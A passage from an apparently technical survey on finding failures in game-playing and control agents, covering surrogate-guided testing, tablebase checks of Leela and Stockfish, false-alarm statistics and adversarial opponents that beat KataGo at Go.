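Suppose p* is 0.5, and the fast test detects 90 per cent of failures but also flags 10 per cent of sound positions. A candidate with a failure probability of 0.3 tests positive 34 per cent of the time, and a positive result raises its probability to 0.79. The fast test is therefore worth 0.34 × (0.79 − 0.5), or about 0.1 of a failure. For a candidate with a probability of 0.01, a positive result raises it only to 0.08, which is still below p*, so the test is worth nothing. The method therefore uses its fast tests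 on doubtful candidates that a positive result could raise above p*.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this on chemical data with 300 exact queries per run. On one drug dataset, the exact test alone found an average of 218 targets. Adding a fast test with a 10 per cent false-positive setting raised the average to 244 with two fast queries per exact query and to 250 with five. At a 30 per cent setting, the gains were smaller, from 213 to 226 with two fast queries and to 230 with five. MF-ENS explored more than a competing method early on and fell behind it, but overtook it in the second half of the budget.

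These gains would be harder to get in games. The two tests ran in parallel, so the fast queries took no time from the slow ones. There were 1,495 fast queries, five for each exact one, and each took a fifth as long, so together they took as much time as 299 exact queries. On a single processor, they would nearly double the computation for a gain of 15 per cent. To be worthwhile, the fast test has to be far faster than the slow one, as the target's bare network was in the Go search.

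The simulated errors were also unusually easy to detect, because Nguyen and colleagues flipped labels at random. A short search and a long search by the same engine share a network, so they are more likely to misjudge the same positions. The fast test would then miss many neighbouring failures together, and checking the neighbours would not reveal them.

Choosing a query also takes time. MF-ENS needed about 30 seconds to score 1,000 candidates when it could not rule any out, which is about the time Stockfish spent on one board in the puzzle study. Careful planning makes sense when each check takes many minutes, but for shorter checks it may be better to use a simpler ranking and run more of them.

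### Learning from weaker agents

The failure probabilities are hard to estimate when failures are very rare, because a searcher can check thousands of candidates without finding a failure to learn from. A surrogate model, a fast learned predictor of an expensive test's result, can be trained on examples from other sources.

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used records from earlier versions of an agent to find failures in the final one. They tested one agent that drove a simulated car and another that kept a simulated humanoid standing. The final humanoid agent fell only about once in 110,000 episodes, although its training had taken only 300,000. Earlier versions fell much more often, so they trained a network on records from those versions to predict failure from the starting situation and the stage of training. To test the final agent, they drew a batch of random starts, ran the agent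 from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed.

The median number of episodes before a failure fell from 110,000 with random testing to 33 with the predictor for the humanoid, and from 1,000 to 5 for the car. Time fell by a smaller factor because the predictor needed training. For the humanoid, random testing took 77 hours, while the predictor took 70 minutes to train and 6 minutes to test with, a 61-fold reduction.

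This depends on the weaker agents failing in similar ways to the final one. The predictor only needs to rank the starts correctly, so it would work equally well if every predicted failure rate were half the true one. But if training has removed the old weaknesses and the final agent has a new one, the predictor will rank the wrong starts highest. Rerunning the starts that had caused failures in training was less reliable, and for one humanoid agent, none of them still caused a failure.

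Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor to estimate how often an agent fails. They tested risky starts more often than random sampling would. To correct for this, they weighted each result by the start's natural probability divided by its probability of selection. For example, if the predictor flags 1 per cent of starts and half of 1,000 tests go to those, each flagged result gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each unflagged one 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the agent then fails on 50 flagged starts and no others, its estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 0.1 per cent, although it failed in 5 per cent of the tests.

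This method needed 750 episodes for the car instead of 11,000, and 15,000 for the humanoid instead of 510,000, to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95 per cent of the time. Even with a poor predictor, the estimate is right on average as long as every start that can fail could be selected, but it is unstable. In the example, a single failure among the unflagged starts would triple the estimate. Until one turns up, the estimate looks steady but is too low.

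### From ranking to searching

Uesato and colleagues could choose only among the starts they had sampled. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, used the predictor to construct new starts. Their tool, INDAGO, changes a starting situation step by step to raise its predicted risk, often beginning with one that caused a failure in training, and runs the real agent only on the result. INDAGO found 50 per cent more failures than the sampling method of Uesato and colleagues across a parking task, a walking humanoid and a simulated car on a track.

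A search that only maximizes predicted risk may keep finding the same weakness. In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) added a second goal that rewards situations unlike those already chosen. They grouped failures by how the agent moved and counted each group as one distinct failure. On the parking task, the median number of distinct failures rose from 5 to 7, but total failures fell from 14.5 to 10. On the car task, distinct failures rose from 3 to 5.5. On the humanoid task, both methods found a median of one distinct failure.

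They also report finding the first failure 18 to 67 per cent sooner. But INDAGO's times hardly varied between runs, so they may mostly reflect a preset search time.

*DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these tools, replaces the direct prediction of success or failure with a world model, a network that learns how the agent and its surroundings behave from one step to the next. It uses the model to simulate several episodes from each start. At every step, it multiplies the probability that the episode ends there by the predicted probability that this ending is a failure. It then adds up these products within each episode and averages the totals across episodes.

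Each method could run 50 situations in the real simulator. The table gives the average number of new failures for the best combination of predictor and search method.

| Task | DreamTest | Strongest baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 | 29% |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 | 22% |
| Driving (DonkeyCar) | 12.2 | 6.8 | 79% |

Random testing found fewer than one failure on the parking and driving tasks and at most four with the humanoid. With the humanoid, the gain over the strongest baseline could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The best search method differed between tasks, so a tester with a new agent wouldn't know which to use.

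Xu and colleagues corrected two problems in earlier tests. The training records came from earlier versions of the agent, so they reran the recorded situations with the final agent, and 2 to 10 per cent of the outcomes changed. They also stopped counting exact repeats of recorded failures. On the driving task, a genetic search guided by DreamTest produced an average of 36.8 failures, but 33 of them were repeats. Xu and colleagues suggest that the predictor was accurate enough to keep the search in one dangerous area, while less accurate predictors let it move elsewhere. Ranking 3,000 fresh tracks avoided this problem.

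DreamTest needs fewer real tests than random testing to find the same number of failures, but it may not take less time once training is included. Its best results used ten world models, each of which took about an hour to train for the driving task. A run of 50 tests on that task took 25 to 30 minutes, so ten hours would allow roughly 1,000 random tests. At the rate observed for random testing, these would find up to about 14 failures, as many as DreamTest found in its 50 tests. Training the models is worthwhile if the tester reuses them, or if each real test needs a physical robot or a person's attention.

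### What would change in Go or chess

All of these studies tested agents that control vehicles or bodies, not board-game engines. A simulator can directly detect that a robot has fallen over, whereas a Go evaluator only estimates how good a position is. A surrogate trained on those estimates would also learn the evaluator's errors, so a search for the highest predicted risk could return many positions that the evaluator evaluates incorrectly.

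The training records would also be less useful, because a self-play log doesn't record which positions the engine misjudged, whereas a driving log records whether each episode ended in a crash. To get those labels, the searcher would have to run the evaluator on positions where weaker versions of the target go wrong. These could be older networks or the target itself with less search. Their failures may differ from those of the full-strength target, especially if extra search removes the simple mistakes and leaves the deep ones.

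Small changes to the starting position affect the result more in board games than in the control tasks. The control tasks describe each start with 24 or 47 numbers, and moving a robot's knee slightly usually changes the result little, while moving a pawn one square can turn a win into a loss. A predictor that relies on similar inputs having similar results would therefore need many more examples for board games, unless the search stays within a family of closely related positions, as the Go search did.

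DreamTest's main idea, learning how actions change the environment, would add little here because a game program already implements the rules exactly. A surrogate would instead have to predict the evaluator's result, and improve on the target's own network, which already gives a useful sign of possible failure in a single call.

### Filters that can lose failures

The triangle-inequality filter in the Go search never discards a variant that would pass the full check, but a learned filter can. Biagiola and Tonella chose predictors that raised few false alarms, even if they missed many failures. On held-out training records, their predictors identified 17 per cent of the failures in parking, 48 per cent for the humanoid and 12 per cent in driving. These figures partly reflect failures of earlier, weaker agents. INDAGO uses the predictions to guide its search rather than as a strict cut-off,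 so it can still reach some of the failures that the predictor would have rejected.

A filter can be useful even if it rejects most failures. Suppose a million positions contain 100 failures, and a filter passes 10,000 positions that include only 12 of them. A searcher with 1,000 evaluator queries would expect to find 0.1 failures at random and 1.2 with the filter. With 10,000 queries, the searcher would find all 12 with the filter, compared with an expected one at random. The filter is no help after that, because the other 88 failures are among the positions it rejected. A searcher with far more candidates than queries should therefore care mostly about what fraction of the passed positions are failures. Someone who wants to find every failure in a small set, or estimate how many there are, must also consider the rejected positions.

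The two kinds of filter work well together. When KataGo ran 50 simulations, nearly half of the variants still passed the exact Go filters and went to the evaluator. A learned filter could rank these variants so that the evaluator checks the most promising first. The exact filters would already have removed variants that could never count as failures, and the evaluator could still reach a real failure with a low rank if the budget allowed.

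### Keeping some queries for random candidates

A searcher who checks only the candidates the filter recommends never learns which failures the filter misses. The results can even make a bad filter look better, since every confirmed failure comes from an area the filter already flagged. Checking random candidates can expose a new kind of failure and provide examples from outside that area for retraining the filter. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) corrects its surrogate during testing by retraining it when there are many results and reweighting its predictions when there are few. The method still adapts slowly if the original surrogate is poor.

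Random checks also limit the damage from a bad filter. For estimating failure rates, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random testing alongside the guided method with an equal budget. The tester uses the random estimate if the random tests find several failures, and the guided estimate otherwise. This takes at most about twice as many tests as random testing alone. In a search for failures, a smaller share of random checks may be enough. If 10 per cent of the queries go to random candidates, a search with a good filter loses about a tenth of its yield. Even if the filter finds nothing, the search still finds a tenth as many failures as a purely random one would.

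Random checks are weak evidence when failures are very rare. If one rejected position in 10,000 is a failure, 100 random checks have only a 1 per cent chance of finding one. Drawing more of them from just below the filter's cut-off would improve the odds, provided that every rejected position keeps some chance of selection. The searcher should record those chances, which are needed to weight the results and estimate how many failures the filter has missed.

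## Endgames with known answers, and how evaluator errors become false alarms

Random checks can show how many failures a filter misses only if the evaluator judges the checked positions correctly. For chess endings with few pieces, and for some small games, exact answers can replace the evaluator. A searcher can then count a program's mistakes without false alarms.

### Leela against perfect play

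*On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) used endgame tablebases (tables of perfect play) to test Leela Chess Zero on nine kinds of ending with three or four pieces, including the kings. It tested every won or drawn position in which at least one legal move would worsen the result, counting mirror images as one position. Leela chose one move in each position. The move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, but not if it only delayed a win.

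Haque's thesis (2021), also called *On the Road to Perfection?*, added longer searches and a 1 per cent sample of positions from a five-piece ending, queen and rook against queen. The table shows how often the stronger of two networks made mistakes.

| Simulations per move | Four pieces (20.6 million positions) | Queen and rook against queen (830,716 positions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (network only) | 47,581 mistakes, 1 in 434 | 1 in 54 |
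| 400 | 714 mistakes, 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 1,170 |
| 800 | 249 mistakes, 1 in 83,000 | 1 in 1,940 |
| 1,600 | 89 mistakes, 1 in 232,000 | 1 in 3,600 |

With three pieces, the network made five mistakes in 54,031 positions, and 400 simulations removed them all. The five-piece column probably exaggerates the effect of one extra piece, because Haque chose an ending with unusually long wins.

The weaker network came from early in training, after 60 updates. Even with 1,600 simulations, it made about 80,000 mistakes on the four-piece endings, more than the strong network made without search.

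When an exact table supplies the correct answers, querying the target takes longer than looking them up, which is the reverse of the Go search. For queen against queen, looking up the answers and storing them took about 36 processor hours, while running Leela at all four settings took 30 days.

### Which endings stay hard

Haque and colleagues sorted the positions by decision depth. For a won position, this is the number of half-moves to checkmate with best play. For a drawn one, it is the length of the longest mate that a losing move would allow. The network without search erred most often at depths that are rare in the tables, even when the mate was short. This suggests that it was trained on too few such positions, but the researchers did not count them in Leela's training games.

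With 400 simulations, Leela solved nearly all the short mates. Most of the remaining mistakes were at greater depths, but the error rate didn't rise steadily with depth. A long win can begin with an easy decision. For example, the longest win with queen and rook against queen takes 131 half-moves, and the network chose a winning move at once.

In some positions, search made Leela's choice worse. Haque lists 19 four-piece positions in which the network's first choice was right, but the searches with 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations all chose a wrong move. These positions make up about a fifth of the 89 mistakes at 1,600 simulations. The five-piece sample has another 27 such positions.

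In one pawn ending, White wins by pushing a pawn to d4. Both sides then promote, and White wins the queen ending that follows. Leela's network scored that queen ending above 0.99, but it scored the positions leading to it as close to a draw. Leela therefore preferred a king move that only draws. The search reached the queen ending after about 2,200 simulations, and Leela switched to the pawn move at 2,700.

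This happens because a long search depends mainly on the average of the network's values and less on the policy. If those values are wrong throughout a branch, the search can't correct the move until it reaches positions beyond all of them.

A search can take a long time to correct a mistake. In one position with queen and rook against queen, Leela chose a winning move for the first 36 simulations and then drawing moves until simulation 80,187. Comparing its choices after 5,000 and 80,000 simulations would have shown no disagreement, because it chose the same drawing move both times. If the target had run 20 simulations and the evaluator 80,000, the comparison would have produced a false alarm, because the target's move was right.

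Several of the 19 positions are very similar. Three have pawns on b4 and b7 and differ only in where the kings stand. The 89 mistakes therefore probably represent fewer than 89 separate weaknesses.

### Stockfish and Leela on the same endings

Sadmine, Husna and Müller ran a similar test in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, using Stockfish 15.1 and Leela 0.29 on about 18 million positions from 17 kinds of ending. Without search, Stockfish spoiled 1.47 per cent of the wins and 1.67 per cent of the draws, while Leela spoiled 1.32 and 1.07 per cent. Most of Leela's advantage came from the four-piece endings, where it erred in 0.9 per cent of positions and Stockfish in 1.5 per cent. On the five-piece samples, both erred in 1.6 to 1.7 per cent.

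These figures are a poor guide to the engines' real strength. The researchers set both engines to a rating of 2850, the highest Stockfish's rating limit allowed. At limited ratings, Stockfish adds noise to its choice of moves, so some of its mistakes may be deliberate. Stockfish's network returns only a score for a position, and the researchers don't explain how they got moves from it without search.

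Sadmine and colleagues also gave both engines 400 nodes on four sets of positions. Both engines made far fewer mistakes, and Leela still made fewer than Stockfish. But equal node counts favour Leela, because a Stockfish node takes far less computation than a Leela node.

The most useful result for someone searching for failures is that Stockfish's error rate varied with whether White was attacking the pawn. With king, queen and rook against king and pawn, Stockfish erred in 0.39 per cent of won positions when the pawn was under attack and in 0.08 per cent when it was safe. Testing only positions with an attacked pawn would find failures about five times as fast as testing the others. In most of the other endings, however, mistakes were less common when the pawn was under attack.

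Both studies' measurements of the engines are out of date, since Stockfish has reached version 19. Anyone could repeat the studies with current versions, because the right answers have not changed.

### Over 50,000 misjudged Connect Four positions

Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, studied even smaller games, training AlphaZero on Tic-Tac-Toe and comparing its value network with the true result of every legal position. The program learned to play perfectly against a perfect opponent, but the network was badly wrong in about 4 per cent of positions, often evaluating won positions as lost. Its errors were largest in positions rarely or never seen in training. Search hid these errors by letting the program avoid such positions or look past them to the end of the game.

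They then tried Tic-Tac-Toe on a 4 by 4 board and Connect Four, which were both too large to check completely. To reach unfamiliar positions, they made the program play 100,000 games against itself and forced it to take the move that its search rated least likely. They kept the positions near the end of these games, where a program can work out the true result.

A position counted as a failure if the squared error of the network's value was above 1. Values run from −1 to +1, so an error this large means the network favoured the wrong player. The method found 52,768 such positions in Connect Four, with an average squared error of 2.36, or a typical error of about 1.5 out of a possible 2.

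Forcing bad moves takes very little computing and needs no model of where failures are. But Grupen and colleagues don't report how many positions they checked, and they didn't compare the method with random moves. The failures are also errors of the value network alone, so with search the program might still have chosen the right move in many of these positions.

In the 4 by 4 game, the method found 10,241 positions that three separately trained networks all misjudged. The networks began from different random settings and played different games, but they were trained by the same procedure, which presumably neglected the same kinds of position each time. A second copy of an engine, even one trained from scratch, may therefore share the first one's errors.

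Grupen and colleagues also changed the training so that the policy and value would agree more closely, and added reflected or rotated positions. This cut the average squared error on the Connect Four failures by 45 per cent. Some of that gain may come from how they chose the positions, because the test was built from one network's mistakes and a different network would usually do better on them. Testing another AlphaZero, trained without these changes, on the same positions would show how much.

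### What exact tables cost

Programs build tablebases backwards from checkmate. A position is a win if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. Captures lead to endings with fewer pieces, so the program has to build the smaller tables first. Promotions lead to endings with the same number of pieces but fewer pawns, so it starts with the endings that have no pawns and adds one pawn at a time.

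The tables grow more than a hundredfold with each extra piece. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Syzygy Bases* gives 939 megabytes for all endings with three to five pieces, 149 gigabytes for six and 16.7 terabytes for seven. revoof reports in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* that the seven-piece set took five months to build in 2018, partly on a machine with 384 processor threads and over a terabyte of memory. The set covers 424 trillion positions.

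Eight-piece endgames have about 90 times as many positions as seven-piece ones. Ronald de Man, who wrote the generator and posted as syzygy (2018), estimated in *7-men Syzygy attempt* that building the largest eight-piece table would need about 41 terabytes of memory. According to a later post in the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion*, splitting the tables with pawns would reduce this to about 4 terabytes, but the full set would probably still fill one or two petabytes.

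Lichess' *Op1* describes a partial set of eight-piece tables that takes up 63 terabytes. It includes only positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file, so neither can promote until something is captured. This restriction removes most of the endings that the builder would otherwise have to solve first. The set covers 1.3 per cent of all eight-piece positions but about half of those that occur in games. Lichess says that full eight-piece tables are "not on the horizon".

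For positions with more than seven pieces, a searcher can still use the tables by playing out the line that is supposed to refute the target's move. If the line gets down to seven pieces, the tables give its result, although either side might have played better earlier.

A table's values are exact only under the rules used to build it. A table may count a position as a win even if winning takes more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, although a player could claim a draw in a real game. The searcher has to check that the table and the target use the same rules.

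### How often Stockfish misses a known solution

For larger positions, a searcher can test the evaluator on puzzles with published solutions. *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) tested Stockfish 17 this way before using it to judge a neural network's moves. The paper compared Stockfish's move with the first move of the solution on 1,000 Lichess puzzles with unusual material, such as three queens on one side.

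| Search depth | Agreement | Mismatches in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.2% | 28 |
| 15 | 98.8% | 12 |
| 20 | 99.2% | 8 |
| 30 | 99.4% | 6 |

Mészáros and colleagues chose depth 20 because depth 30 took much longer and did only slightly better. When they limited the search by time instead of depth, agreement rose from 98.8 per cent at 0.05 seconds to 99.4 per cent at 1.5 seconds. Because there were only eight mismatches at depth 20, the true mismatch rate there could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.6 per cent.

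The mismatches may include positions where Stockfish was right. If a puzzle has two ways to give checkmate, Lichess accepts both, but this comparison apparently counted only the published move as correct.

The larger problem is that the solutions also come from Stockfish. According to *New Puzzles are here!*, Lichess generated the first 650,000 puzzles with Stockfish 12, using 40 million nodes per position. Lichess's description of the full collection lists versions 12 to 15. The test therefore measures how often Stockfish 17 agrees with longer searches by earlier versions. A position that all these versions misjudge would either count as agreement or never have become a puzzle.

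Puzzles are also easier to judge than most positions, because Lichess selects them for having one clearly best move. On 100 ordinary positions, Stockfish 17 at depth 20 matched the labels from a short Stockfish 16 search only 63 per cent of the time. Most of the mismatches are probably between moves of similar value, which a search for the agent's mistakes would ignore if it required a minimum loss.

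### From error rates to false alarms

An evaluator that is right 99.5 per cent of the time can still produce mostly false reports. Suppose a searcher sends it 100,000 candidates, and the target fails in 100 of them. The evaluator detects 90 per cent of the failures and raises a false alarm on 0.5 per cent of the other positions. It then reports:

- 100 × 0.9 = 90 real failures
- 99,900 × 0.005 = about 500 false alarms

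Only 90 of the 590 reports, or 15 per cent, are real failures. Sound positions outnumber failures by 999 to 1, so even an evaluator that is rarely wrong about any one position produces mostly false alarms.

The problem gets worse as the target improves. With 1,600 simulations, Leela made 89 mistakes in 20.6 million four-piece positions. If Haque had used this evaluator instead of a tablebase, it would have reported about 80 of those mistakes and raised 103,000 false alarms, so fewer than one report in a thousand would have been correct.

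A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. If another evaluator with the same error rates examines the 590 reports, it confirms 81 of the 90 real failures and 2 or 3 of the 500 false alarms, so 97 per cent of the reports it confirms are real failures.

The gain is much smaller if the two evaluators tend to be wrong about the same positions. For the table, we assume that the second evaluator always repeats some fraction of the first one's false alarms, and repeats the rest at the usual rate of 0.5 per cent.

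| False alarms that always repeat | Real failures left | False alarms left | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 2.5 | 97% |
| 1% | 81 | 7.5 | 92% |
| 10% | 81 | 52 | 61% |
| Half | 81 | 251 | 24% |
| All | 81 | 500 | 14% |

The odds show why such a small overlap matters. Before any check, the odds that a candidate is a failure are 1 to 999. Each time an independent check reports a failure, it multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.005 = 180. If half the false alarms repeat, the second check multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. In the last row, adding the second check makes the results slightly worse, because it misses nine real failures and removes no false alarms.

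The size of the overlap for real engines is unknown. Grupen and colleagues found thousands of positions that three networks all misjudged, but they don't report how many only one or two misjudged. Sadmine and colleagues separated the four-piece positions where only Leela erred from those where only Stockfish did, but they don't report how many both got wrong. Tablebases would make the overlap easy to measure by running both engines on the same endings and counting how often the second fails where the first has failed. The overlap could still be different in positions with 20 or 30 pieces.

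If a filter cuts the 100,000 candidates to 1,000 and keeps 80 of the failures, the same evaluator reports 72 real failures and about 5 false alarms, so 94 per cent of the reports are real after a single check. But this assumes that the false-alarm rate stays at 0.5 per cent. A filter that selects for strange positions, or for disagreement between engines, may well pick positions that are also hard for the evaluator.

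### Why the worst-looking position looks too bad

Searchers usually examine the positions with the largest apparent errors first. Some of these are positions where the evaluator's noise happened to make the target look bad. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest of many tends to be too high. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a similar paper, traces the name of this effect to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler.

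*Optimizer’s curse* quotes an example from Smith and Winkler in which three options are all worth zero. If someone estimates each one with normally distributed noise and picks the highest estimate, that estimate is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the true value. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* notes that with 30 options, the excess is about two standard deviations.

The table shows this for positions where the true loss from the target's move is zero and the evaluator's estimate of that loss has a standard deviation of 0.05, on a win-rate scale from 0 to 1.

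| Positions compared | Expected excess, in standard deviations | Apparent loss of the worst one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| 30 | 2.0 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 0.24 |

The worst-looking of 1,000 good moves therefore appears to lower the win rate by 0.16. Noise of this size hardly matters in a search for losses of 0.5, as in the Go study, because 0.5 is ten standard deviations away. With a threshold of 0.15, the same noise would produce about 135 false alarms per 100,000 sound positions. Noisier estimates, such as MADRID's averages of four games, can create much larger apparent failures.

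The excess shrinks when the true values differ widely, because the position ranked first then tends to be the one that is truly worst. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some figures from their simulation in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* but found that this pattern still held.

Their remedy is to pull each estimate towards what one would have expected before seeing it. If the true losses have mean m and variance τ², and the noise has variance σ², the corrected estimate is

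m + (x − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where x is the observed loss. With m = 0 and τ = σ = 0.05, an apparent loss of 0.16 becomes 0.08. If all the positions are equally good, τ is 0 and the correction removes the whole loss.

This formula assumes that true losses follow a normal distribution, but most moves lose almost nothing and a few lose the game. In the same example, the formula would halve a real loss of 0.6, although noise of 0.05 could almost never produce a loss that large. A prior with many zeros and a few large losses would handle both cases better. If the searcher has queries left, measuring the position again is simpler, because the noise in the new measurement did not affect which position was chosen.

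### Checking the reported failures

Each step in the following procedure deals with a different source of error:

1. **Evaluate the position again and ignore the first score.** In football, this means playing new games with new random seeds. Stockfish on one thread would simply repeat its answer, so the searcher can swap the colours instead. This step removes the excess from picking extremes, but not an error that the evaluator makes every time.

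2. **Use an engine from a different family.** A position found with Leela should go to Stockfish, and the reverse. If the position has seven pieces or fewer, a tablebase is better than either. Because Stockfish's training has drawn on Leela's scores, agreement between the two is weaker evidence than the 97 per cent in the example suggests.

3. **Give the evaluator a larger thinking budget, and record its answer at several points.** The extra cost is small because few candidates remain. In the example, the first check of 100,000 positions at 800 simulations takes 80 million simulations. Checking the 590 reports at 10,000 simulations each adds only 5.9 million. The evaluator should also judge the positions after the target's move and after the supposedly better one, since a search from the original position may neglect either move. A longer search by the target is a separate test, which shows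 whether the failure persists when the target has more time.

4. **Report how many candidates the search screened.** Readers also need to know how the filter chose them, what loss counted as a failure, and how many reports each check rejected. With these numbers they can estimate the share of false alarms themselves. Ten blunders from 1,000 random positions would mean that the target errs about once in 100, while ten from 100 million would mean about once in 10 million.

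The searcher can also measure the error rates by mixing control positions into the batch. For example, 1,000 tablebase positions where the target chose correctly should produce about five false alarms if the rate is 0.5 per cent. Tablebase positions where the target blundered would show how many real failures the evaluator misses. The rates may differ in positions with more pieces, so a strong human player should still check a sample of the final reports, and can confirm at least the plainest mistakes.

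## Go positions that lead to lost games, and what training on them repaired

A reported failure can pass all of these checks and still never lead to a lost game, because the engine may never let an opponent reach the position. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* gives an extreme example, a handmade Go board on which Black has a simple winning plan. Black connects its separate groups one by one, and whenever White threatens to cut two of them apart, Black connects those two immediately. When KataGo plays both sides, it loses 40 per cent of the games as Black. But the board looks nothing like one from a real game, and nobody has shown how to steer KataGo into it.

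Lan and colleagues' search with added stones leaves the same question open. An alternative is to train an opponent that starts from an empty board and can only place stones or pass. If it wins by exploiting a blunder, it has found both a position that the target misplays and a way to reach it. Search-contempt also reaches its positions through full games, but it does so by changing how an existing engine searches rather than by training a new player against one particular target.

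### Training an opponent against one target

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues described an early version of this method in *Approximate Exploitability* (2020). If the target never changes, beating it is an ordinary single-player learning problem. The ideal solution is the best response, the strategy with the highest average result against that target. In two small games, where the exact best response can be computed, their learned opponents won 86 to 97 per cent as much as the best response did.

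The method was less successful in chess. It beat a copy of AlphaZero that had trained for 50,000 steps, but failed once the copy had trained for 100,000. The researchers think it failed because the attacking player never won a game and so had nothing to learn from.

In 2022 and 2023, the team behind the hand-made board used a similar method against KataGo:

1. The opponent starts with a small, random network. One evaluation takes about a forty-eighth of the computation of KataGo's 40-block network.
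2. It plays against a fixed copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves.
3. When it searches, it chooses its own moves by the usual formula. For KataGo's moves, it samples from KataGo's policy.
4. It first plays early, weak versions of KataGo and moves on to a stronger one after winning more than half of its games. Once it can beat the latest network without search, KataGo gets more and more visits, up to 131,072 per move.

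The third step lets the opponent plan to exploit KataGo's mistakes. Suppose KataGo's policy gives a 90 per cent probability to a move that loses and 10 per cent to the only move that saves the game. An ordinary search would eventually assume that KataGo plays the saving move, and would score the position at about −1 for the opponent. Sampling KataGo's moves from its policy gives an average score of about 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the opponent plays for that position. This sampling ignores KataGo's own search, but it worked well even when KataGo searched heavily. The fourth step gives the opponent some early wins to learn from, which the chess experiment lacked.

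The opponent needs to run KataGo's network on positions of its choice, but it doesn't need to read the network's weights. It uses 600 visits per move. In a follow-up study, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) estimate that about half of these visits query KataGo's network, or about 300 per move. KataGo's reply, by comparison, can take up to 131,072 visits.

Most of the computing used in training goes to running KataGo's search. Training the strongest opponent took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, but less than 2 per cent as many games. An earlier version, trained with about half as much computing as the strongest, won 94 per cent of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move.

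Samvelyan contrasts this compute-heavy training with MADRID, the football search, which needs no training. But avoiding training doesn't always save much computation. Training the team's first successful opponent took only 20 processor days, while the three MADRID runs took at least 25, though in a different game and on different hardware.

### The final score as the judge

The rules determine who has won, so the method needs no reference evaluator and avoids the false alarms that one could cause by misjudging a position.

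A loss doesn't strictly prove that the target blundered. White gets a 6.5-point bonus, which rules out draws, so one colour must lose even under perfect play. This hardly matters here, because the opponent plays very badly. It played over 2,300 games on a public Go server and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it can't simply be better at Go than KataGo, because beginners can beat it.

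Counting only lost games can also understate failures. In 50 games against KataGo with a million visits per move, the opponent won 41. A Go expert on the team found that it had also reached a winning position in five of the nine games it lost. KataGo was therefore in a lost position at some point in at least 46 of the 50 games.

The score doesn't show which move lost the game. It also depends on the scoring rule, which led to a dispute about the first opponent.

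### Dead stones and the scoring dispute

When people finish a game of Go, they agree which stones are dead, meaning their owner could not save them, and remove them before counting. Computer programs often use Tromp-Taylor rules, which count every stone left on the board as alive, so a player who wants credit for killing a group has to capture it before the game ends.

The first opponent exploited this difference. It secured one corner and scattered stones through the rest of the board, where KataGo could have captured them. KataGo, playing without search, passed instead. The opponent then passed too, which ended the game with the opponent's dead stones still on the board, so KataGo got no points for the territory around them. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 games. After its last move, its predicted winning margin averaged 134.5 points, even though one more pass would make it lose by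 about 86.

Lan and colleagues objected that people do not normally decide a game this way, and that KataGo would win under a realistic count. Timbers and colleagues had already conceded the same about their Go result. In one of their games, AlphaZero's network rated the losing pass as a certain win. A longer search lowered the estimate to 0.23, but by then the pass had received so many visits that AlphaZero still played it.

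*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* defends the KataGo result by noting that KataGo had trained under these rules, among others, and receives the rules as an input. The team had also switched off KataGo's optional features for human scoring. KataGo therefore did lose the game it was set to play. But Lan and colleagues are right that the result reveals little about how well KataGo reads the board. The weakness was also easy to reduce, since only 8 visits per move cut KataGo's losses from all of the games to 15 per cent.

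The team then changed KataGo so that it could not pass while the result might still change. The first opponent lost all 1,000 games against this version. A new opponent, trained against it from scratch, found a different weakness, now called the cyclic attack:

1. The opponent builds a small group that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's stones now form a ring.
2. Over many moves, the opponent surrounds the ring from outside.
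3. KataGo doesn't notice the danger and plays elsewhere until it can no longer save the ring.
4. The opponent captures the ring and wins by a large margin.

This attack doesn't depend on how the players count dead stones, because the opponent captures KataGo's stones. It also doesn't depend on the ban on passing, since the opponent won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against ordinary KataGo with 4,096 visits. Testing without the ban was necessary because the ban had created another weakness. In some positions, whoever moves first in a shared area loses stones there, so both players should pass. Another opponent learned to set up such positions, but it could beat only the modified KataGo.

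A person can carry out the cyclic attack too. The team's Go expert learned it from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that the network counts the empty points next to a ring of stones several times, because information travels round the loop without any sign of where it started. The team compared pairs of boards that differed by one or two stones, which completed or broke the ring without changing which groups were safe. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. Such consistency checks could test for this weakness without playing a game.

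### The last move that could have won

The opponent still won 82 per cent of its games when KataGo had a million visits per move and 72 per cent when it had 10 million, although each figure comes from only 50 games. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good home hardware.

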